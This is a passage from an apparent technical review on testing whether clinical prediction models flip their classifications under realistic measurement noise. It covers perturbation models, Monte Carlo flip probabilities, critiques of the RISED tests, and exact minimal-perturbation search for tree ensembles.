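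A viewpoint article without experiments proposes a file for each model that lists every laboratory input's unit, measurement procedure, platform, calibration status, reference interval and known imprecision. This list contains much of what a tester needs for the laboratory part of a perturbation model. The article also suggests using Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model on many random versions of the inputs, to estimate how measurement uncertainty affects the output.

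Some errors are too large to count as noise. A creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL is about 133 µmol/L. If a data interface passed 133 to the invented model as mg/dL, the log-odds would exceed 100 and the risk would be practically 1. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) mentions glucose values of 99,999 in its hospital data. Checks on the incoming data should catch these errors. If a test of measurement noise included them, we couldn't tell which problem caused a flip. But the checks can also remove real values. The cardiac study acknowledges that some of the extreme outliers it removed may have been real.

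Rounding is a much smaller error, but it matters for models whose predictions jump. If the laboratory reports creatinine to one decimal place, 1.5 covers everything from 1.45 to 1.55, which adds an error with an SD of 0.03. The tester should add the noise and then round to the laboratory's precision. Otherwise the test will include values such as 1.46, which falls below the earlier tree's split at 1.50 even though the hospital would record it as 1.5.

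Whole-number columns, such as a count of previous admissions, need different treatment. Prakash and colleagues round them after adding noise, so a value changes only if the noise reaches 0.5, and they had to inflate the noise to get any changes. For a count, it is simpler to state the probability that the recorded count is one too high or one too low.

### Vital signs

Blood pressure and heart rate can change within minutes because of pain, posture or conversation, so test changes based on analytical error alone would be too small. Wards record both often, so a tester can estimate the variation directly from pairs of readings taken a few minutes apart in patients whose treatment did not change. Dividing the SD of the differences by √2 gives the SD for a single reading. If the differences in blood pressure had an SD of 8.5 mmHg, a single reading would have an SD of about 6 mmHg.

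*Repeatability of Blood Gas Parameters* reports a study of this kind in critically ill patients. The difference between venous and arterial carbon dioxide pressure had to change by more than 2 mmHg, or 32.4%, before clinicians could be 95% confident that the change was not natural variation. The study used one intensive care unit and one type of analyser, but its data suit a model of intensive care patients better than data from healthy volunteers do.

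Staff also round vital signs by hand. A nurse may write 80 for a systolic pressure of 78 or 83, and Lengerich and colleagues found a sudden change in pneumonia patients' risk of death at 80. If the records contain far more multiples of ten than expected, the tester can vary each of these values across the range it probably represents.

### Miscoded categories

An error in a diagnosis has no numerical size, unlike an error in a blood result. For categorical inputs like this, Scher and Trügler suggest a table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance that each recorded category should have been another one.

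The probability of each input change must be conditional on the recorded value, but audits often report error rates conditional on the patient's true condition. For example, if 20% of patients have diabetes, 15% of those patients have no diabetes code, and 1% of the other patients have a code by mistake, then of every 1,000 patients, 30 have diabetes without a code and 792 correctly have no code. A patient without a code therefore has a 30/822 = 3.6% chance of having diabetes. The same calculation for patients with a code gives the chance that the code is wrong.

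| Recorded | Probably no diabetes | Probably diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.964 | 0.036 |
| Diabetes | 0.045 | 0.955 |

Using the audit's 15% directly would change the records of patients without a code four times too often. Scher and Trügler describe a symmetric table, in which changes are equally likely in both directions, but hospital coding need not be symmetric.

*Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (2026) gave each value a 10% chance of changing, based on published rates of disagreement between assessments of the same tumour characteristics, which ranged from 5% to 15%. It moved cancer stages only to a neighbouring stage, which is sensible because a pathologist is much more likely to confuse T1c with T2 than with T4.

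Prakash and colleagues had no error rates, so they measured the distance between two categories by the difference in their average outcomes and allowed only changes between nearby categories. In clinical data, this means two diagnoses with the same death rate count as close even if no coder would confuse them. The method also tends to leave out the changes that would move the prediction most, because a good model gives similar scores to categories with similar outcomes.

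Coding errors may not be random. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* (2025) added random and non-random errors to health records and found that every kind reduced accuracy, including errors in variables of little importance. If a hospital records fewer diagnoses for patients who visit rarely, the test should remove codes more often from those patients' records.

### Missing values and the time of measurement

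When a value is missing, software usually fills in an estimate, which is called imputation. Suppose nobody had measured Patient A's lactate and the software used a median of 1.5 mmol/L. A's log-odds would be −1.25 instead of −1.0, below the threshold of −1.099, and A would not qualify for treatment. Patient B, at −0.85, would still qualify.

The perturbation model should account for missing values by deleting measurements at realistic rates and filling the gaps with the hospital's own imputation method. If the clinical model has a column for whether a test took place, that column has to change too. For a patient whose lactate is missing, an SD of 0.2 around the imputed value would be far too narrow, because the true value could be anything plausible for such a patient. Drawing the value from similar patients whose lactate was measured is better but still imperfect, because doctors tend to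 order the test when they are worried, so untested patients probably have lower values than tested ones.

Laboratory results below the detection limit are only partly known. If the record contains only "less than 5", the tester should draw values between 0 and 5 and then process them as the hospital's software would.

The time of measurement matters because a model may use the first value of the day, the latest or the worst. Where readings are frequent, the tester can replace the chosen reading with a neighbouring one from the same patient, which requires no assumption about how errors are distributed. The two readings should be close in time, because a patient can improve or deteriorate over six hours, and a change in the model's classification would then be appropriate.

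### Correlated errors

Errors in two columns can have a common cause. If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, for example, potassium and the enzyme aspartate aminotransferase both appear too high. For errors with SDs s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the tester adds a covariance of r × s₁ × s₂ to the perturbation model. In a logistic model with coefficients a and b for the two inputs, the SD of the log-odds is then

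√(a²s₁² + b²s₂² + 2abr s₁s₂)

In the invented example, the error in creatinine alone gives the log-odds an SD of 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064, and the error in lactate alone gives an SD of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the errors are independent, their combined SD is 0.119. It would be 0.143 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.088 if the correlation were −0.5.

Prakash and colleagues give the noise the same correlations as the dataset, and on the credit data this moved predictions 12% to 17% more than independent noise did at the same budget. In clinical data, though, correlations across patients differ from correlations between measurement errors. Urea and creatinine rise together across patients because kidney disease raises both, while the analyser's errors in the two tests may be unrelated. Noise that copies the correlations across patients therefore simulates a slightly different patient. To imitate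 a repeat sample from the same patient, the tester needs repeated panels of tests and the correlation between the changes from one panel to the next.

The effect of correlated noise on robustness estimates depends on the model and the data. Scher and Trügler compared independent noise with randomly correlated noise on two small datasets. The two kinds of noise gave very similar robustness estimates for individual predictions on one dataset and clearly different estimates on the other.

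### Impossible patients

Independent noise can also break the rules that connect columns. Suppose a table contains a patient's lowest and average systolic pressure over a day, 92 and 95 mmHg, and a tester adds independent noise with an SD of 5 mmHg to each. The noise in the 3 mmHg difference then has an SD of 7.1 mmHg, so the lowest pressure is higher than the average in about 34% of the altered rows. No patient can have such values, so a flipped prediction on one of these rows is not evidence of instability for any real patient.

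Adding noise to each column independently can also make calculated columns inconsistent with the values they are calculated from. A person who is 170 cm tall and weighs 72 kg has a body mass index of 24.9. If noise raises the weight to 75 kg, the index should rise to 26.0, but independent noise could lower it to 24. Such links are easy to overlook in laboratory data. In *Point-of-Care Versus Central Laboratory Measurements of Hemoglobin, Hematocrit, Glucose, Bicarbonate and Electrolytes*, the bedside analyser calculated bicarbonate from pH and carbon dioxide pressure, and haemoglobin from the share of red cells in the blood.

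The remedy is to change only the measured values and then recalculate the rest. For the blood pressure columns, this means adding noise to the individual readings and recalculating the minimum and average. If the table no longer contains the readings, the tester can discard impossible rows, but this makes large changes rarer than intended and so tends to make the model look more robust than it is.

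Changes to categorical inputs need rules too. The breast cancer study flipped the columns for ductal and lobular cancer independently, each with a probability of 10%. A tumour recorded as purely ductal therefore had a 9% chance of becoming both types, a 9% chance of becoming neither, and a 1% chance of becoming purely lobular. Mixed tumours exist, but errors that confuse the two types should mostly change a purely ductal record to a purely lobular one.

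Prakash and colleagues avoid odd combinations of categories by allowing only those that occur in the training data. They also clip numeric values to the observed minimum and maximum. Both steps are easy to automate, but they can exclude real patients who are unusual, and the observed range may include errors such as a glucose of 99,999. Written rules from clinicians and laboratory staff are safer, and the same rules can later constrain a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

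## Estimating how often measurement noise changes a prediction

Once a tester has a perturbation model, the next step is to find out how often its input changes flip a given patient's prediction. This is the flip probability, which is the average of a flip indicator over the perturbation model. If x is the patient's recorded row and e is a change to it, then

flip(x, e) = 1 if class(x + e) ≠ class(x), and 0 otherwise

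flip probability(x) = ∫ flip(x, e) p(e | x) de

where p(e | x) is the probability density that the perturbation model gives to each change. For inputs such as diagnosis codes, a sum over the possible codes replaces the integral. Scher and Trügler work with the same idea and call one minus the flip probability "real-world-robustness".

A flip probability is the chance that a patient's predicted class would change if the laboratory results contained different measurement errors. It is not the predicted risk or the chance that the prediction is wrong.

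The main formula in Scher and Trügler's paper has an extra term, which divides the integral above by ∫ flip(x, e) de, the total volume of input changes that flip the prediction. In the invented logistic model that volume is infinite, because the "do not treat" side of the boundary has no outer limit, so the formula would give every patient a flip probability of zero. The paper's simulation steps and the worked solutions in its appendix leave the term out. It is probably a mistake, and implementations should omit it.

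### Simulation

For most models the integral has no simple solution, but a tester can estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation:

1. Run the model on the recorded row and note the predicted class.
2. Draw n altered rows from the perturbation model, including any rounding and recalculated columns.
3. Run each altered row through the hospital's own software, with the same imputation, model and threshold.
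4. Count the altered rows whose class differs from the original and divide by n.

The procedure needs only the model's output, so it works equally well for a regression, a random forest or a vendor's product whose internals are hidden. To compare two models, the tester should give both the same altered rows, so that differences between random draws do not look like differences between models.

The estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the flip probability and n is the number of draws. For a patient with a flip probability of 20%, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 draws and 0.4 with 10,000.

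When no draw flips the prediction, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a flip may still be possible. A better approach is to calculate an upper limit on the flip probability p. The chance of seeing no flips in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Zero flips in 10,000 draws therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 0.03%. Under the perturbation model, that is usually low enough for a decision about one patient.

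The standard error of the estimated flip probability depends on p and n but not on the number of columns, so simulation can estimate that probability even for models with many inputs. Scher and Trügler warn that simulation suits only models with few inputs, because the number of draws needed to explore the space around a patient grows enormously with the number of columns. Their warning applies to tasks that require exploring that space, such as finding every small pocket where the class changes. Their own results show that the estimates can be stable with many inputs. On a dataset with 32 inputs, they repeated the whole calculation 20 times with 10,000 draws per row, and the robustness estimates from any two runs had a correlation above 0.999. The main difficulty with many columns is specifying a believable joint distribution for all their errors.

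### The exact answer for the logistic model

The invented logistic model does not need simulation. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so if the errors in the inputs are normally distributed, the error in the log-odds is too. With the SDs chosen earlier for creatinine and lactate, the error in the log-odds has an SD, s, of 0.119. Patient A's prediction flips when this error is negative and larger than A's margin, m. The probability is

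flip probability = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A's margin is 0.099/0.119 = 0.83 SDs, and Φ(−0.83) is about 0.20. B's margin is 4.2 SDs, which gives about 0.00001, or 0.001%. Roughly one measurement error in five would flip A's prediction, compared with one in 75,000 for B, although B's margin is only five times as large.

These figures depend on the assumptions about the errors, B's far more than A's. The table shows the figures recalculated for the correlations considered earlier, and for a lactate SD of 0.55 mmol/L, which includes the full biological variation from the 2014 list.

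| Assumption about the errors | SD of the log-odds | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.119 | 20% | 0.001% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.143 | 25% | 0.025% |
| Correlation of −0.5 | 0.088 | 13% | practically 0 |
| Independent, lactate SD of 0.55 | 0.282 | 36% | 3.9% |

The larger lactate SD less than doubles A's flip probability but multiplies B's by nearly 3,000, because B's prediction flips only in the far tail of the error distribution, where a modest increase in the SD greatly raises the probability. A tester can say with some confidence that A's class is unstable, but can call B's stable only if the lactate error is small.

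The normal distribution also leaves out blunders, such as a mislabelled tube. VentureBeat, a technology news site, cites a 2006 study that put laboratory errors at between one in 214 and one in 8,316 results. Even the lower rate is about nine times as high as B's calculated flip probability. Not every blunder would flip B's prediction, but for patients far from the threshold, blunders could easily cause more flips than ordinary noise.

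If the boundary is flat and the errors are symmetric around the recorded values, the flip probability cannot exceed 50%, because at least half of the errors move the patient away from the boundary or along it. This limit does not apply to a model with jumps. Suppose a tree recommended treatment only for creatinine values between 1.45 and 1.55 mg/dL. Measurement error with an SD of 0.08 mg/dL would move a patient recorded at 1.50 out of that range 53% of the time, so the class predicted from the recorded value would be the less likely one.

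### Whether a second test would disagree

The 20% figure for A is based on the assumption that the recorded creatinine and lactate are A's usual levels. A clinician considering a second blood test wants a different figure, the chance that its result will disagree with the first.

For that comparison, the SD of the log-odds rises by a factor of √2, from 0.119 to 0.168, because both results contain errors. A's margin is then 0.59 SDs, and the chance of disagreement is Φ(−0.59), or about 28%. For B, the chance is 0.15%.

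The 28% rests on four assumptions:

- A's condition has not changed between the samples.
- The two errors are independent and have the same SD.
- The errors are normally distributed.
- Nothing apart from the first result indicates whether A's usual levels are higher or lower than recorded.

The last of these assumptions often fails. If A's previous five creatinine results were all near 1.3, the 1.5 is probably a high reading, and a second test is more likely to come back lower and flip the prediction. The tester should then centre the simulated values on an estimate that combines the old results with the new one. The independence assumption can fail too. If the same analyser reads both samples 3% high, that shared error cannot make the results differ.

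### Why distance to the boundary is not enough

Some robustness scores use the distance from a patient's row to the nearest row in the other class. Scher and Trügler argue that this distance does not determine how likely a chance error is to flip the prediction. They give two reasons, and a pair of invented rules can illustrate them.

The probability that measurement noise changes a prediction depends on the shape of the decision boundary as well as the patient's distance from it. Suppose a model classifies patients as needing treatment only if their creatinine is at least 1.42 mg/dL and their lactate is at least 1.8 mmol/L. Patient A, at 1.5 and 2.0, is one SD of measurement error above both cut-offs. An error in either result can flip the prediction, with a total probability of 1 − 0.84² = 29% if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Patient B has the same creatinine but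 a lactate of 4.0, and is just as close to the nearest part of the boundary. Only an error in creatinine is likely to flip Patient B's prediction, so the probability is 16%.

The other reason is that errors are larger in some directions than in others. If a rule used only lactate, with a cut-off 0.1 mmol/L below A's value, noise would flip A's prediction 31% of the time. If it used only creatinine, with a cut-off 0.1 mg/dL below A's value, the figure would be 11%, because creatinine has the smaller error.

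The tester can solve the problem of direction by measuring each change in SDs of its own error and allowing for correlations. The distance to a flat boundary then gives the flip probability exactly. For A, this distance is 0.83. Scher and Trügler accept that a better distance measure would help with direction but point out that it would not help with the boundary's shape. In the two-cut-off rule, both patients are exactly one SD from the boundary, but their flip probabilities differ by a factor of almost two.

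The boundary's shape can matter more as the number of inputs grows. With 20 independent inputs, the combined error is typically about 4.4 SDs long, even though it is usually only about 1 SD in any one direction. The error would flip the prediction only 0.1% of the time if the boundary were flat and 3 SDs away, but nearly every time if the boundary surrounded the patient at that distance. Real boundaries fall between these extremes, and a logistic model without curves or interactions has a flat boundary.

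Scher and Trügler tested the argument on three datasets, none of them clinical. They trained a small random forest to separate two species in the Iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. They trained a neural network on the Ionosphere data, which has 32 numeric inputs after they removed two categorical ones. For both, they compared each test row's flip probability with its distance to the nearest row that the model put in the other class. The two measures ranked the rows somewhat differently and had different distributions. Many rows had a flip probability close to zero, which barely changed farther from the boundary, while the distance kept growing.

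The agreement between the distance score and the flip probability depended on the size of the assumed noise, and it was closest at a size determined by the classifier. The actual measurement error may not be that size. Some of the disagreement may also come from the search algorithms, which find the nearest row only approximately. The experiments therefore show that a distance score from standard software is a poor substitute for a flip probability, but they do not show how much of the gap is due to the boundary's shape.

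The third dataset is closer to clinical practice because it comes with real error estimates. Scher and Trügler trained a neural network to predict from 10 weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. The weather data include 10 alternative sets of values for each hour, which they used to calculate how uncertain each variable was in that hour and how the errors were correlated. The clinical equivalent would be a perturbation model for each patient, estimated from that patient's own repeated panels.

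The flip probability was close to zero for many of the hours and did not exceed 50% for any of them. Distance alone could not have shown this. However, 10 versions are too few to fully describe the errors in 10 variables, because a covariance matrix calculated from them always has at least one direction with no variation. The simulation could therefore miss some flips. A hospital with only a few repeated panels per patient would have the same problem and would do better to pool patients with similar values.

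### From one patient to a cohort

A hospital may also want to know how many of its patients would change predicted class because of measurement noise. The direct method simulates the noise for every patient and averages the flip probabilities. When the noise is small, a short formula gives a good approximation and shows which factors determine the total.

Suppose the log-odds of the hospital's patients have a density of f at the threshold, meaning that a narrow band of width w around the threshold contains a fraction f × w of the patients. A patient whose margin is m has a flip probability of Φ(−m/s). Adding up the patients on both sides of the threshold gives

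flip rate ≈ 2f ∫₀^∞ Φ(−m/s) dm = √(2/π) × f × s ≈ 0.8 × f × s

If 5% of patients have log-odds within 0.1 of the threshold, the band is 0.2 wide and f is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. With s = 0.119, the flip rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.119 = 2.4%, or 24 patients in every 1,000. If the hospital tested everyone twice, the two predictions would disagree for √2 times as many patients, about 34 in 1,000. Individual flip rates can vary widely around the average, and the same cohort could include A, at 20%, and B, at 0.001%.

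The formula assumes that the density barely changes within a few noise SDs of the threshold and that the errors have about the same SD for all patients in that range. It works badly for a single tree, which gives large groups of patients identical scores. Where the formula applies, doubling the noise doubles the flip rate. The rate is also almost zero if few patients score near the threshold, even if the inputs are noisy. A low flip rate can therefore depend as much on where the threshold is as on how robust the model is.

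### Flip rates in the RISED tests

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a cohort flip rate in a set of tests for clinical models before deployment. The test changes every patient's row in a specified way, measures the share of patients whose predicted class changes, and averages that share over several kinds of change. The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for this average is below 5%, and fails if the whole interval is above 5%. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". The paper offers 5% as an adjustable starting value, and whether it is sensible depends on what a flip would mean for patients.

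They first tried the tests on 10,000 synthetic patients with 20 variables. An XGBoost model trained on 8,000 of them had an AUC of 0.961 on the other 2,000, mainly because the outcome was generated from the model's own inputs. They tested four input changes: random noise at 5% and 10%, and multiplying everyone's age by 1.05 and 1.06. The flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the higher noise level. The average was 6.4%, with an interval from 5.8% to 7.0%, so the model failed.

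The average depends on which changes are tested. Both age changes gave rates below 5% and both noise levels gave rates above 5%, so testing noise alone would have given an average of about 9% or more. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on both the model and the chosen changes, and that the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling patients. They present random noise as a baseline and recommend that hospitals test the changes they expect to encounter, such as new units or a different coding system. Multiplying age by 1.05 turns a 70-year-old into a 73.5-year-old, which is hard to defend as another way of recording the same patient.

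The reported figures also imply a flip rate of about 8% or more at the 5% noise level. Halving the noise therefore reduced the flip rate by about a fifth at most, although it should have halved under the small-noise formula. Jumps in the tree model could explain this. If a tree splits exactly at a whole number, such as two previous admissions, even tiny noise moves about half of the patients with that value across the split. Adding noise to counts and yes-or-no columns would then produce many flips that no real measurement error could cause.

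Another result from the same cohort also suggests that the noise caused large jumps in the score. Only 3.6% of the patients had a predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the threshold, but the higher noise level flipped the predictions of 10.1%. At least 6.5% of the patients, and so most of those who changed class, must have started outside this band, although Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the instability is concentrated in patients near the boundary. Counting the patients with borderline scores would have badly underestimated the flip rate.

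On the same synthetic data, logistic regression had an average flip rate of 2.7% and a random forest 1.9%, and both passed. All three models had almost the same AUC. This is further evidence that AUC is a weak indicator of local robustness, although one synthetic dataset is not enough to establish which type of model is more robust in general.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then trained XGBoost models on six public datasets. Four of these were American health surveys.

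| Dataset | Test rows | Average flip rate (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 7.8% (4.1 to 12.3) | inconclusive |
| Hospital readmission in diabetes, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.04% (0.02 to 0.06) | pass |
| Survey, cardiovascular disease, 2024 | 1,950 | 1.1% (0.8 to 1.5) | pass |
| Survey, diabetes, 2023 | 5,423 | 1.7% (1.4 to 1.9) | pass |
| Survey with examination, diabetes, 2021–2023 | 820 | 2.7% (2.0 to 3.3) | pass |
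| Telephone survey, heart disease, 2024 | 8,978 | 3.6% (3.3 to 3.9) | pass |

The heart disease result is inconclusive mainly because there were only 61 test patients, so drawing more noise samples for each patient would not help much.

The readmission model's low flip rate of 0.04% is more likely due to the threshold than to robustness. The tests use a reference threshold of 0.50, and a weak model of an uncommon outcome (this one has an AUC of 0.636) gives very few patients a risk near 0.50. With f close to zero, the flip rate will be close to zero too. According to the paper's abstract, the model passes "by three orders of magnitude", but 0.04% is 125 times smaller than the 5% limit, or about two orders.

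The surveys fit this explanation, because the flip rate rises with the share of participants who had the outcome (7.5%, 11.2%, 13.1% and 21.1%, in the order of the table). As an outcome becomes more common, more people tend to have predicted risks near 0.50. A hospital that wanted to prevent readmissions would probably set its threshold much lower, where more patients' predicted risks lie, so the passes in the table are little evidence of how stable its decisions would be.

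RISED also includes a threshold-shift test, which keeps the patients' data and the model fixed. It moves the threshold from 0.50 to each of 17 values between 0.10 and 0.90 and records the largest share of patients who change class. A share above 10% counts as a failure. The largest share was 19.9% for the synthetic patients, 49.1% for the readmission data and 64.2% for the telephone survey. Only the survey with laboratory measurements, at 9.8%, was close to the 10% limit.

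These figures come from moving the threshold, with each patient's data unchanged, so they do not measure local robustness. Each is also the maximum over a very wide range of thresholds. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that two-thirds of the telephone survey's participants would change class if the threshold moved anywhere between 0.10 and 0.90, but 64.2% is the maximum over that range. In the synthetic cohort, moving the threshold by 5 percentage points changed the class of only 2.0% of patients in one direction and 1.6% in the other. The test still helps to check the flip rates. Almost half of the readmission patients changed class at some threshold, almost certainly the lowest, so many of them must have had risks between 0.10 and 0.50. A noise test with a threshold in that range would probably find many more flips.

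### Other studies that add noise

Much of the work on noisy inputs measures prediction error instead of flips. Levene and Harris calculate their upper limit on a network's average squared error at noise levels from zero to one population SD of each column. They then divide each limit by the error without noise and plot the ratio against the noise level, which they call a robustness curve.

In the breast cancer data, the limit reached twice the noise-free error when the noise was 0.30 of a population SD. In the heart disease data, it was still slightly below twice the noise-free error at a full SD. The breast cancer network had a much smaller error even after doubling, because its noise-free error was 0.020, compared with 0.106 for heart disease. The noise also affected all 30 breast cancer inputs but only the numeric inputs, a minority of the 28, in the heart disease data. Levene and Harris's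 summary index, which compares only the shapes of the curves, ranks breast cancer as more robust, even though its limit reached twice the noise-free error at a lower noise level.

Realistic measurement errors usually fall near the left-hand end of such a curve. In the invented hospital, the measurement error is 0.07 of the population SD for creatinine and 0.13 for lactate. To estimate flip probabilities, a tester can count class changes in the same altered rows, which takes almost no extra work.

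The earlier *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers* (Chuah, Kruger and colleagues, 2022) also measured accuracy. It used blood samples from 159 children, 83 of whom had an autism diagnosis, and six types of classifier, each with five blood measurements as inputs. Chuah and colleagues either added random noise to the values or replaced a share of them with random draws from the same column, creating 1,000 noisy datasets at each noise level. Accuracy started above 90% and fell by about 4 percentage points for every 10% of values replaced, reaching 50%, the level of chance, when they had replaced every value. Added noise reduced accuracy less, but it made the accuracy of the random forest, which had only 16 trees, much more variable.

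These results do not isolate measurement noise in a new patient's data, because Chuah and colleagues retrained each classifier on every noisy dataset. A change in accuracy could come from the noisy test values, the different model or both. *Table2Image* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a measure that counts changes of class. It compares two random versions of the same disturbance and scores a patient as 1 if the predicted classes differ, or by the difference in predicted probabilities if the classes agree. However, the disturbances include wrong training labels and irrelevant extra columns, so this measure also includes the effects of training.

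*Impact of Medical Data Imprecision on Learning Results* (2020) was an early study of how imprecise laboratory results affect predictions about the course of hyperthyroidism, in which the thyroid gland produces too much hormone. According to VentureBeat, the researchers generated imprecise versions of the records of 2,460 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. In one example, they shifted a 34-year-old woman's test results by up to 1% to see how her predictions would change. They found that predictions in abnormally low or high ranges of two thyroid tests could easily change from correct to wrong, or vice versa.

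The study also points out that imprecision may affect a model's predictions more than a doctor's, because doctors do not rely on laboratory tests alone and know from experience how imprecise the results are. A model has only the numbers in the row, unless its developers supply the imprecision as well. The same research group tried this in *Predicting Disease Progress with Imprecise Lab Test Results* (2021), which builds a range of imprecision for each input into the training. That method still treats the range as a set of limits. Estimating a flip probability also requires the probabilities of the values inside the range, which the paper leaves to future work.

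## Finding the smallest change that flips a prediction

Estimating a flip probability requires a believable error distribution for every column, which a hospital may not have. A simpler approach is to find the smallest change in the patient's data that would flip the prediction. Most of the methods for this come from machine learning security, where researchers call this change the minimal adversarial perturbation because they are concerned with someone altering the data on purpose.

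For a recorded row x, the problem is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to class(x′) ≠ class(x)

where x′ is an altered row and d is the distance between the two rows. The altered row must be one that the same patient could have had. In the invented model, age therefore stays fixed.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states the problem this way but assumes that the original prediction was correct. A clinical tester should drop that assumption, because a wrong recommendation can be unstable too.

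A prediction is locally robust if the smallest change that flips it is larger than any plausible error. If that change is smaller, a flip is possible, but the size of the change does not show how probable a flip is.

### How the choice of distance changes the answer

The logistic model's prediction for Patient A flips once the log-odds fall by 0.099, and many combinations of changes in creatinine and lactate would do this. Which combination is smallest depends on how the tester measures distance. The table shows the smallest change under four distance measures, using error SDs of 0.08 mg/dL for creatinine and 0.2 mmol/L for lactate.

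| What the tester minimises | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Distance in error SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in creatinine alone | −0.12 | 0 | 1.54 |
| Change in lactate alone | 0 | −0.20 | 0.99 |
| Largest single change | −0.05 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| Straight-line distance | −0.04 | −0.14 | 0.83 |

One error SD of creatinine moves the log-odds by 0.064, and one of lactate moves them by 0.1. If distance is the largest change in any single input, the smallest change that flips the prediction moves both inputs by the same number of SDs, so the distance is 0.099 / (0.064 + 0.1) = 0.60. The straight-line distance is 0.099 / √(0.064² + 0.1²) = 0.83, the same figure that gave A's flip probability of 20%. If distance is the sum of the changes in all inputs, the smallest change that flips the prediction moves only lactate, because it has the most effect per SD.

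The choice of units also affects which change counts as smallest. Measured in error SDs, a fall of 0.20 in lactate is smaller than a fall of 0.12 in creatinine, so lactate is the more likely cause of a flip. Raw units reverse the order and would suggest double-checking the creatinine result instead.

Rounding can remove some of the disagreement. If the laboratory reports both results to one decimal place, the smallest recorded change that flips A's prediction is a lactate of 1.8 instead of 2.0, which puts the log-odds at −1.10, just below the threshold. This change is one error SD, and it is the smallest whether the tester measures size by the largest single change, the straight-line distance or the sum. Lowering both results by 0.1 would also flip the prediction, but the fall in creatinine alone is 1.25 SDs.

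### An exact answer for one tree

A decision tree has no slopes to calculate with, but the problem is still easy because each leaf corresponds to a box in the input space. Suppose a patient reaches a leaf because their creatinine is below 1.56 and their lactate is below 1.7. The leaf's box then contains every input that meets both conditions, whatever the patient's age.

Chen and colleagues use these boxes to find the smallest flipping change exactly:

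1. Work out the box for each leaf by following the splits down from the top of the tree.
2. For each leaf with the opposite class, measure how far each of the patient's inputs lies outside the box. An input already inside its range needs no change.
3. Take the largest of these gaps as the distance to that leaf.
4. Choose the leaf with the least distance.

The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

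### A two-tree example

With several trees, the class depends on the sum of their outputs, so a change that affects only one tree may not flip the prediction. The two invented trees below give Patient A log-odds of −1.00 and use a threshold of −1.099, both the same as in the logistic model.

- Tree 1 adds −0.50 if creatinine is at least 1.42, and −0.56 otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds −0.58 if creatinine is at least 1.56. Below that, it adds −0.50 if lactate is at least 1.7 and −0.56 if it is lower.

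Two leaves in one tree and three in the other make six combinations. Each distance is the largest single change from A's values, measured in error SDs.

| Creatinine | Lactate | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Log-odds | Class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 to 1.56 | at least 1.7 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | treat | 0 (Patient A) |
| at least 1.56 | any | −0.50 | −0.58 | −1.08 | treat | 0.75 |
| below 1.42 | at least 1.7 | −0.56 | −0.50 | −1.06 | treat | 1.0 |
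| 1.42 to 1.56 | below 1.7 | −0.50 | −0.56 | −1.06 | treat | 1.5 |
| below 1.42 | below 1.7 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −1.12 | do not treat | 1.5 |
| below 1.42 and at least 1.56 | any | −0.56 | −0.58 | −1.14 | impossible | none |

Only one possible combination changes the class, so the smallest change that flips the prediction is a fall of just over 0.08 in creatinine together with a fall of just over 0.3 in lactate. The distance is 1.5 SDs if measured by the larger of the two falls and 1.8 SDs if measured in a straight line.

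A tester who varied one input at a time would miss this flip, because A's prediction stays the same at every creatinine value when lactate is 2.0 and at every lactate value when creatinine is 1.5.

The impossible combination can also make a shortcut underestimate robustness. Suppose the tester adds up the lowest output each tree could give if no input changed by more than slightly over one SD. Tree 1 could give −0.56 and tree 2 could give −0.58, for a total of −1.14, which suggests that a flip is possible at that distance. But these outputs can't occur together, because one needs creatinine below 1.42 and the other needs it to be at least 1.56. The shortcut never overlooks a flip, but it can prove A's prediction robust only up to one SD, when the correct figure is 1.5.

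### Larger ensembles

Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the ensemble grows. An ensemble of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. According to Chen and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues showed in 2016 that the general problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

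The search can be feasible for a small model with few inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that for K trees with at most n leaves and d inputs, the work is also limited by a multiple of (2Kn)^d, because the boxes can overlap in only a limited number of ways. For 100 trees with eight leaves and three inputs, that is 1,600³, or about 4 billion, which a computer can handle. With 20 inputs the formula gives about 10^64, so the bound is of no practical use for a typical clinical table.

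Kantchelian and colleagues solved the problem with mixed-integer programming. For each split, a variable that must be 0 or 1 records which side the altered row falls on. A general-purpose solver then minimises the distance from the original row, while requiring that the leaves be consistent with the splits and that their summed outputs give the opposite class. If the solver finishes, its answer is exact.

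VeriGB, Einziger and colleagues' tool for boosted trees, uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver instead. An SMT solver determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. VeriGB writes each path to a leaf as a list of conditions, requires exactly one path per tree to apply, and adds up the trees' outputs. It then requires every input to stay within the limit and the predicted class to differ from the original. If no values meet all these conditions, the prediction is robust within the limit. To save time, VeriGB removes leaves that lie beyond the limit before the solver starts. It also restricts whole-number columns, such as a count of previous admissions, to whole numbers.

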